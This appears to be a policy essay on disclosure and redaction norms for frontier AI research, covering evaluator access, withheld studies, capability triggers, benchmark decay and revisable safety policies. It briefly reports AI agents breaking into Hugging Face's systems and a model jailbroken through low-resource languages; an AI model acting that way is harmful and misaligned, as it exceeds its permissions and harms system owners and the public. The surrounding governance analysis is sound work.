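| Anthropic's lowest tier | Anything, since it must approve the report | Yes, by withholding approval | No right reported |
| METR's November report on Anthropic | Any non-public information | No right reported | Yes, with a list of the evidence affected |
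| Anthropic's terms for embedded METR staff | Information in narrow categories set beforehand | No right reported | Yes, and METR can dispute the cuts |
| OpenAI's terms for Apollo | Confidential information | It can ask | Yes, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions |

METR wrote its heavily redacted November report under a separate agreement that allowed much broader cuts than Anthropic's terms for embedded staff, so the report does not show how those terms will work. A company with any right to redact a report can also delay it if there is no limit on how long the company may take to read the draft. A norm should therefore set a deadline for that review, perhaps ten working days.

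Limits on access can hide more than redactions do, because a reader may learn that a company cut a passage, but an evaluator cannot list documents it never knew about. At OpenAI, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. None of the four assessors can read the internal messaging system, according to Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale, quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Still, these terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" Sam Altman promised in September. Anthropic's terms have gaps too, since METR's staff do not automatically see the architecture of its models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants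 s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries about leaks to other companies but generally tries to share such details when they matter enough.

Evaluators may also soften a report themselves, which rules about what a company may cut would not reveal. METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research investigated an incident in which agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The investigators had planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, and they received a fuller set of transcripts only on their last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings but told readers that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

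Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. But regulators choose those examiners, while Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators and can decline to invite them back. METR accepts no payment from the companies, which removes one source of pressure, but it still depends on them for access.

### A study withheld without a safety reason

NIST never published its 2024 study of AI safeguards, reportedly to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. The case shows what can happen when nobody has to register a restriction. The researchers tested Meta's Llama model, an avatar generator and other systems. They prompted Llama in languages such as Russian and Gujarati and got it to share information about joining terrorist groups. They also found that some categories in NIST's own guidance on AI risk were too vague to use, according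 to The Decoder.

NIST could have had a good reason to withhold some of the 139 techniques the researchers found, but it had none to hide their number or the criticism of its guidance, both of which it could have published at L0. A former NIST employee said similar studies had already been very difficult to publish under President Biden.

The companies had representatives at the exercise, so they could start on repairs. Other developers with similar weaknesses and organisations trying to follow the guidance learned nothing. In July 2025 the new administration called for the same kind of testing. The public knows about the study only because people involved spoke to the press. If NIST had been required to make a log entry, it would have had to give a reason for withholding the report, and outsiders could have asked about it when its review date passed.

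### OpenAI's pretraining figures

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures that AI companies usually keep secret. They concern pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the log-perplexity of its models since GPT-3.5, which is

−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where N is the number of tokens in a test text and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. OpenAI used a snapshot of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. Assuming natural logarithms, a score of L means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of e^(−L).

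| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Unknown, but Pachocki expects new abilities |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on this and other measures, and not to cross them until they can monitor their models better. Companies will struggle to agree on a limit if each hides how close it is to reaching it. Pachocki admitted that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent.

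The figures probably help rivals a little. They show only a small improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, followed by a large one up to GPT-6.2. A company that had lost interest in pretraining might now spend more on it. But the figures don't show what OpenAI changed, and most rivals can't measure their own models on the same scale because they don't have OpenAI's test text. Microsoft could measure its MAI-2 Base, which scored 0.819, because OpenAI let it use the text and the model divides text into tokens in the same way as OpenAI's.

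Keeping the test text private prevents outsiders from checking the figures. Publishing it would let them check, but developers could then train on it. An independent body could hold a different text and run every company's models on it. The companies would also need to report results per byte of text, so that a model that divides text into longer tokens does not look worse than it is.

### Answering the trade-secret objection

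Companies can object that such disclosures give away expensive research. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes pretraining figures as closely guarded trade secrets. Nathan Calvin, quoted by Mowshowitz, replied that the figures cannot be that sensitive if OpenAI was willing to publish them. This goes too far, because OpenAI's decision shows only that one company could accept revealing them, and its figures happened to show it improving quickly. Anthropic also faces restrictions on what it can say after its stock market listing, at least until 14 December, so its failure to publish similar figures by early December is weak evidence of its motives.

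It is better to ask companies for partial disclosure. A company can publish how fast its models are improving without giving the cause, and let an evaluator examine the cause in private. If an exact figure would reveal too much, the company can publish a range and release the figure once a rival's public model has caught up. These measures would not have made METR's November report fully checkable, because the redacted causes were central to its forecast. In such a case, readers at least need to know how much the conclusion depends on what they cannot see. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, told readers this in one sentence, stating that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions apart from the cuts it pointed out.

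A company might also respond to a disclosure rule by collecting less evidence, since it cannot be required to publish results it does not have. A norm can discourage this by requiring certain tests as well as a record of the results.

### A minimum public record

A short public entry for each withheld result would tell outsiders a good deal without giving away the details. For the malware prompts, it might look like this:

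| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Dates | Found on 3 March, registered on 10 March |
| Claim | The safeguard blocks reworded versions of the known prompts in 94 per cent of attempts |
| Material withheld | 2,000 prompts, and parts of six transcripts |
| Reason | Safety, because other developers' models may have the same weakness |
| What would end the need for secrecy | The four developers fix their models, or someone publishes equivalent prompts |
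| Who decided | The committee's members, including one from outside |
| Who has seen everything | Two outside testers and four developers |
| Importance to the claim | High, in the outside testers' judgement |
| Review | 10 September, with release unless a new committee extends the restriction |
| Challenges | An address, and a promise to reply within 14 days |
| Fingerprint | A hash of the withheld file |

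If a laboratory publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of a withheld file, people can check later that the file it releases is the original. The laboratory should add random data to the file before computing the fingerprint. Otherwise someone could guess a short prompt and use the fingerprint to confirm the guess. If the laboratory is withholding details for commercial or legal reasons, it should say so.

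Sometimes even this entry might reveal too much, for example when the finding is a weakness in widely used encryption. The laboratory could then give a sealed entry to an outside body, which would include it in a public count of withheld results and publish it later. When AI systems produce findings in bulk, one entry could cover a batch that shares a reason for withholding and a review date.

Somebody also has to check that the entries are true. Navaie suggests random audits of published research, and the same method would work here. If ten of a laboratory's 200 entries were false, an auditor who compared 20 entries, chosen at random, with the withheld material would have a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry.

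## Writing rules that change with capability, and revising them

A review date on a log entry makes a committee reconsider one withheld result, but the rule the committee applies can also go out of date. A drafter can write triggers (stated conditions that change which disclosure rule applies) into the norm, and decide in advance who will revise the rest of the norm and when.

### Choosing a trigger

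| Trigger | What it measures | How it goes out of date | How someone can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named models ("anything as capable as GPT-4") | Resemblance to a known system | Ordinary models overtake the named one, so the rule covers nearly everything | Argue that a new model is different |
| Training compute | Operations used in training | Better algorithms need fewer operations for the same ability | Train on a larger model's answers, or use more computing when the model answers |
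| Benchmark score | Success on a fixed set of questions | Scores reach the ceiling, or the answers leak | Train on the questions |
| Demonstrated dangerous capability | Whether a model, or a person using it, can do a specific harmful task | Better models appear before the study ends | Test the model with poor prompts or too few tools |
| Replication lag | How long outsiders take to reproduce withheld work | Past lags are longer than future ones | Count only the replications that someone announced |
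| Checking capacity | How many results are waiting, compared with what reviewers can handle | AI speeds up both research and review | Approve results without reading them |

Training compute appeals to legislators because it is the only one of these that a laboratory knows before training the model. But if better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that took 10^25 operations to train in mid-2024 would take less than a fifth of that by the end of 2026, and a fixed limit would no longer cover it.

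A publication norm should rely heavily on replication lag and checking capacity. The norm assumes that others cannot yet repeat the work and that someone still has time to examine it, and these two measures track whether that remains true. Neither shows whether a result is dangerous, so the norm also needs tests of dangerous capability. Those tests are slow and expensive, so a laboratory can use a benchmark to decide when to run one.

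### How benchmarks wear out

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that Epoch AI launched in July 2025. The best model then scored about 5 per cent, or 6.25 according to *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a page on the forecasting site Manifold. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later reached 13 per cent. By September 2026 the score was 97.6 per cent, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's introduction to the model that achieved it. A rule that applied above 50 per cent would have gone from covering no model to covering all the best ones in 14 months. Few people expected this, and at one point traders in Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave only a 4 per cent chance that any model would reach 90 per cent by the end of 2026.

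Epoch AI once estimated that about one FrontierMath problem in 20 contained an error, but in June 2026 it corrected or removed 42 per cent of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven. If the recorded answers to all 19 were wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62 per cent on the original version. A rule that applied only once a model scored above 70 per cent could then never have taken effect, and nobody would have known why until the errors were found.

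OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. That access probably doesn't explain GPT-5 Pro's results, since five of the eight problems the model solved at least once were among the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld. Still, no company should have the answers to a test that determines which rules apply to it.

In 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, as part of its work on the Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the ability to do such tasks unaided was a key part of the framework's "Medium" risk level for autonomy.

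In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that an earlier model had often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of those, or about 82 tasks, had serious flaws, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. A skilled programmer with no inside knowledge might therefore have got stuck at around 84 per cent, and the best model had already reached 80.9 per cent. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. Every leading model it tested could recall parts of some problems or solutions, so any further rise in the score might well have reflected memory more than skill.

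Old tests can also understate progress. ExploitBench measures how well models turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on it, and OpenAI's previous model scored 78.5. On a version built from flaws from the previous three months, Astra scored 39 per cent and its predecessor 5.5. Astra's score was 1.3 times its predecessor's on the old test and seven times its predecessor's on the new one, though the new one may simply be harder.

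A norm that uses a benchmark should state when that benchmark will be replaced. For example, the trigger could move to a named successor once the best score passes 80 per cent or an audit finds errors in more than one question in 20. The stricter rule would apply until the successor is ready. Unsolved problems make good successors because no model can have memorised the answers. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 of them, all still unsolved as of August 2026, but each loses this advantage once someone publishes a solution.

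### Precise rules, broad standards and the burden of proof

A publication norm can be a precise rule, such as "withhold the weights if the model scores above 50 per cent", or a broad standard, such as "withhold whatever would significantly help an attacker". Outsiders can easily check whether a laboratory followed the rule, but its threshold becomes outdated. The standard lasts longer but depends on the judgement of whoever applies it.

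Anthropic has moved from rules towards standards. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 originally set capability levels and matched them to required safeguards. Anthropic (2026) explains that these levels proved far more ambiguous than expected. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

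Numbers can be ambiguous as well. One threshold in the February 2026 version was AI that could "compress two years" of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the growth of AI's abilities or doubling researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant the former. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed came with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The policy uses a different baseline, and its threshold also depends on whether automation is the cause. But even if an estimate matched the policy's definition exactly, a range that wide would include values both below and above the threshold.

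Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for the safety of their systems. The July version concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument, and suggests that third parties should judge. A publication norm that relies on a standard likewise needs a judge with no stake in the decision.

When evidence is ambiguous, much depends on who has the burden of proof. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra's hacking ability was "Critical", the highest level in its framework. The company added monitoring on that basis, and by the launch it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. If it had waited for proof, the extra monitoring would have started later.

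The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with high-impact capabilities, and it presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold. A publication norm could work the same way. A certain test score would send a paper to review unless its authors showed why it shouldn't, and any colleague would have the right to request a review of other work.

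The drafter also has to choose what happens to a restriction if nobody reviews it on time, perhaps because the reviewers are busy. Most restrictions should then expire, since the people who would benefit from lifting one may not know it exists. If the restriction covers a method that could cause mass deaths, the decision should instead pass to another body, because nobody can undo a release.

### If-then commitments

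An if-then commitment is a promise that if an AI model has a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place, with a delay if the safeguards aren't ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, works through an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The tripwire is a model that can give a malicious person without expertise a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction by guiding them through it. Karnofsky imagines someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months having a chance of success above 10 per cent. If a model can do this, its developer must ensure that determined users cannot get such advice from it and that terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain its weights.

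People who disagree about when this will happen can agree to the same commitment, because until then it requires little more than testing. A publication norm can take the same form, for example "if novices with public AI models can carry out this method, withhold the detailed steps".

Nobody can safely run the real experiment, so developers test easier tasks and act when a model gets near the tripwire. How near depends on how long the safeguard takes to prepare. If it takes m months and ability doubles every d months, preparation has to start when ability reaches a fraction

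1 / 2^(m/d)

of the tripwire. METR's latest doubling time for the time horizon is 3.6 months. At that rate, if a safeguard takes six months and the tripwire is a horizon of 24 hours, work on the safeguard has to start at about 7.6 hours.

Karnofsky accepts that such commitments work poorly for some risks, especially harms that build up through many small incidents. A norm based on them could miss a long series of minor papers that together make fraud much easier.

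A burdensome consequence also discourages people from admitting that the condition for it has been met. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic gave this as one reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026. Reaching a higher threshold could have required very costly safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. Authors would have a similar incentive if flagging a paper delayed it by six months. They are more likely to flag it if the first consequence is a week's review.

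Another remedy is to take the less demanding steps that a rule requires at a threshold without waiting to determine whether a model has reached it. As it became harder to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating research, Anthropic promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It published the report for Opus 4.6 even though it had judged that the model fell short of the threshold.

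### Why a rule must be able to loosen

A norm that can only tighten will eventually restrict things that anyone can do. American export controls on computers had this problem in the 1990s, when they limited exports by processing speed. By 1999 Apple's new desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, was fast enough to fall under limits meant for supercomputers. President Clinton had already announced higher limits that summer, but the law gave Congress 180 days to consider them.

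Outdated restrictions also take up the time of people who could be working on current dangers. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky welcomes Anthropic's rewrite partly because some of the old requirements had been distorting the company's safety work.

Tightening and loosening the rules need different procedures. One reviewer should be able to impose a temporary restriction within a day, since delay could make the restriction useless. Lifting a restriction early can wait for a second opinion and a published reason.

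### How often to review

If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows between reviews T months apart by a factor of 2^(T/3.6).

| Time between reviews | Growth in the time horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times |
| 1 year | 10 times |
| 2 years | 102 times |

Quarterly reviews are a reasonable choice for norms about software, mathematics and AI research, because they keep capability growth between reviews below a doubling. Yearly reviews may be enough for norms about the manual steps of laboratory biology, where AI has helped much less.

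In October 2024, after finishing its evaluations three days late, Anthropic extended the interval between them from three months to six to avoid rushed testing. METR's doubling time for that period was about seven months, so a six-month gap meant growth of 1.8 times. The same gap now means growth of 3.2 times. Anthropic had a good reason, since hurried testers can miss what a model can do, but a laboratory could run quick tests every quarter and keep the longer interval for thorough ones.

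Some reviews cannot wait for their scheduled date. In August 2026 OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks while it dealt with the break-in at Hugging Face by agents running on its models and the signs of Critical hacking ability in Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring had not covered every training run and every use of models with tools, and promises changes to the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the rewriting had begun. The framework dated from April 2025, so a purely annual schedule would have put one review four months before these events and the next eight months after them.

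Events that trigger a review of a publication norm could include a leak, a misuse, an outsider's reproduction of withheld work, the retirement of a benchmark, and a backlog of unchecked results. Each needs a named person who watches for it and a deadline for the review. Regularly scheduled reviews are still necessary because some assumptions fail without any such event, as when training a GPT-2 became cheap enough for a hobbyist.

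### How laws and companies revise their rules

The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary, to keep up with changes such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects. This is much quicker than passing a new law, but the AI Act sets no deadline for the Commission to do it.

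California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, gives officials less power but sets them a fixed timetable. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them. If a recommendation took 18 months to become law, the time horizon would grow 32-fold in the meantime at the current pace. The law also requires large developers to review their own safety frameworks at least once a year, and to publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

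Companies can move faster. Anthropic had issued nine versions of its policy by July 2026, five of them that year. The changes went in both directions:

| Date | Change to Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Extended the time between evaluations to six months |
| May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that one security standard had to stop |
| February 2026 | Dropped the implied promise to pause, and added public goals and regular reports on risk |
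| April 2026 | Let the trust that helps oversee the company request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |

OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework cut the four risk levels to two, as Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* describes. This removed the "Medium" level that had depended partly on programming ability, ten months before OpenAI abandoned the benchmark. The company also dropped persuasion from the framework because it did not fit the definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz was unconvinced, and replied that a problem that needs a response from society may still need one from the developer. In May 2026 OpenAI added a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to match the Californian and European rules. It includes a section on how the company approves updates.

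Scholars of regulation use "planned adaptation" for programmes that prepare to revise their rules and also produce the knowledge needed to revise them well. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for such programmes in American environmental, health and safety regulation and found few.

The best-known example is the Clean Air Act, which since 1977 has required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air quality standards every five years. The agency loosened its ozone standard in 1979, and it changed its standards for airborne particles in 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012 and 2024, at gaps of six to 12 years. The American Lung Association had to sue to make the agency finish the review that ended in 1997. The statutory deadline was therefore useful mainly because outsiders could go to court when the agency missed it. Most publication norms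 can't be enforced in court, so they need some other consequence for a missed review, such as letting the restrictions expire.

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American air accidents and recommends changes, but cannot impose them. The Department of Transportation must answer each recommendation in writing within 90 days. A laboratory could give an outside reviewer of its publication rules the same right to a written answer, with a shorter deadline.

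### Weakening under pressure, and trust

Companies that can revise their own rules can drop the ones that become a burden. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, the month it first applied the standard to a model. After competition had made a pause much more expensive, it also dropped its implied promise to pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, argued that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that from then on there were "no commitments, only statements of intent".

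A rigid text would not have removed the pressure. The old policy had an escape clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic could have kept its promise on paper and used this clause, but would then have been tempted to argue that each model added little risk. They preferred an honest revision to a commitment the company would not follow. This is a good argument for revising openly, but they also note that the company still sets its own goals and grades its own progress.

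A norm is harder to weaken if there is a delay before a looser rule takes effect. If the delay is 30 days from when the laboratory publishes its reasons, and the new rule never applies to a case already under review, nobody can change the rule to get one awkward paper out. The laboratory should also state what the old version would require today and why that is no longer right. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* makes a similar comparison, using conditions for a pause that people might have written in 2020. It finds that AI has met or nearly met all of them and concludes that companies should pause. That conclusion holds only if the conditions would have been wise, but the comparison shows how far standards have drifted.

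The other common objection is that people stop trusting rules that keep changing. The angry response to Anthropic's rewrite partly supports this, but many critics had expected some revision. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled employees saying they would revise the policy as they learned more, and objected that this was very different from a commitment that depended on other companies. The escape clause had been in a footnote, but conditions like that belong in the main text.

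Frequent changes also do less damage if they are confined to one place. A laboratory can keep its principles in a short text that rarely changes and put the test scores and time limits in a schedule that it revises on fixed dates. Authors then know where to look. If the laboratory also publishes a comparison of the old and new versions, as Anthropic does for most of its updates, outsiders can judge each change.

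### A one-page norm

The following norm is for an imaginary 150-researcher laboratory that trains its own models and uses AI agents in much of its work. A separate schedule lists the test scores.

1. **Scope.** This norm covers papers, code, data, weights, tools, talks and posts, including anything our AI systems produce.
2. **Default.** We publish. Anyone here can flag a result that could help someone cause serious harm, and a score above the line in the schedule flags it automatically.
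3. **Decision.** A senior researcher, a security specialist and one outsider decide flagged cases by majority within ten working days. If they miss the deadline, the authors may publish.
4. **Reasons.** The panel may withhold only the parts it names, for a reason that someone can test.
5. **Rebuilding test.** We give an AI agent our draft and our earlier papers. If it rebuilds the withheld part, we publish that part.
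6. **Defenders.** On the day of the decision, we brief the people who can reduce the harm and agree what they will do during the delay.
7. **Expiry.** A restriction ends after 90 days unless the panel renews it with new evidence.
8. **Record.** We list every restriction in a public log, with its reason and review date.
9. **Reviews.** We review this norm every three months. We also review it within five working days of a leak, a misuse, an outside reproduction of withheld work, or a public model crossing a line in the schedule.
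10. **Changes.** We can tighten this norm immediately for up to 30 days, and need a full review to keep the change. Looser rules take effect 30 days after we publish our reasons and do not apply to open cases.

#### Testing it on past cases

| Case | What the norm would have done | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Withheld the larger models, renewed the restriction in May, and reviewed it days after the Brown students' release in August | Yes, and the full model could have come out about two months earlier |
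| NIST's study of AI safeguards, 2024 | Withheld some of the 139 techniques at most, and logged the reason | Yes, if managers obey it |
| Google's quantum circuits, 2026 | Withheld the circuits if an agent failed to rebuild them | No, because a specialist could succeed where agents failed |
| Flaws that Claude found in open-source software, 2026 | Made the panel renew thousands of restrictions one at a time | No |

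Given the quantum circuits case, clause 5 needs a human specialist as well as an agent. For flaws in other people's software, clause 7 should defer to coordinated disclosure deadlines and allow one decision to cover a batch of them.

#### Testing it on one finding at three capability levels

Suppose the laboratory's AI system discovers how to make a common type of water-pump controller ignore its safety limits. Water companies need nine months to update their controllers.

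The norm works as intended when capability is low. Public agents cannot rebuild the method, and only an engineer who knows the equipment can use it. The panel publishes a summary, withholds the code and briefs the manufacturer. It renews the restriction twice, each time with evidence that many controllers still need the update, and releases the code after nine months.

At a middle level of capability, an agent rebuilds the code from the draft summary in two days. Under clause 5, the laboratory would then publish the code, which would be a mistake. The agent fails when the laboratory repeats the test without the summary, so the summary reveals the method. The laboratory needs to run the test both with and without the summary. If the agent succeeds only with the summary, the authors should cut the summary until the agent fails, even if that leaves little more than a warning.

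At a high level of capability, an agent can work out the method in an hour from public manuals. Withholding the code then stops only people who can't run such an agent or don't think to. The laboratory's system also reports 40 similar weaknesses in other controllers every Monday, but the panel can judge only five a week. By the deadline two weeks later, the panel has judged ten of the first 40. Under clause 3, the authors may publish the other 30, so the laboratory could release 30 ready-made attacks on water supplies because the panel didn't have time to review them.

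The water companies still need their nine months, and secrecy can no longer provide them. They can do some things sooner, such as disconnecting the controllers from the internet, so a prompt warning is worth more than a long restriction. The laboratory also has to stop finding weaknesses faster than anyone can deal with them. Four clauses change:

- **Clause 3.** If the panel misses the deadline, the case passes to a second panel, and nothing goes out until one of them decides. When more than ten cases are waiting, we stop the system that produces them until the queue is shorter.
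- **Clause 5.** An AI agent and a specialist from outside the project each try to rebuild the withheld part, once from public material and once with our draft. If only the draft makes it possible, we cut the draft. If public material is enough, we withhold only ready-made tools.
- **Clause 6.** If we cannot brief everyone at risk, we tell the responsible government agency and publish a warning that includes what people can do immediately.
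- **Clause 7.** Flaws in other people's software follow coordinated disclosure, and one decision can cover a batch.

The laboratory will lose research time because of the limit of ten waiting cases, so its managers will be tempted to raise the limit. Under clause 10, they would have to publish their reasons and then wait 30 days. The higher limit would not apply to cases already in the queue.
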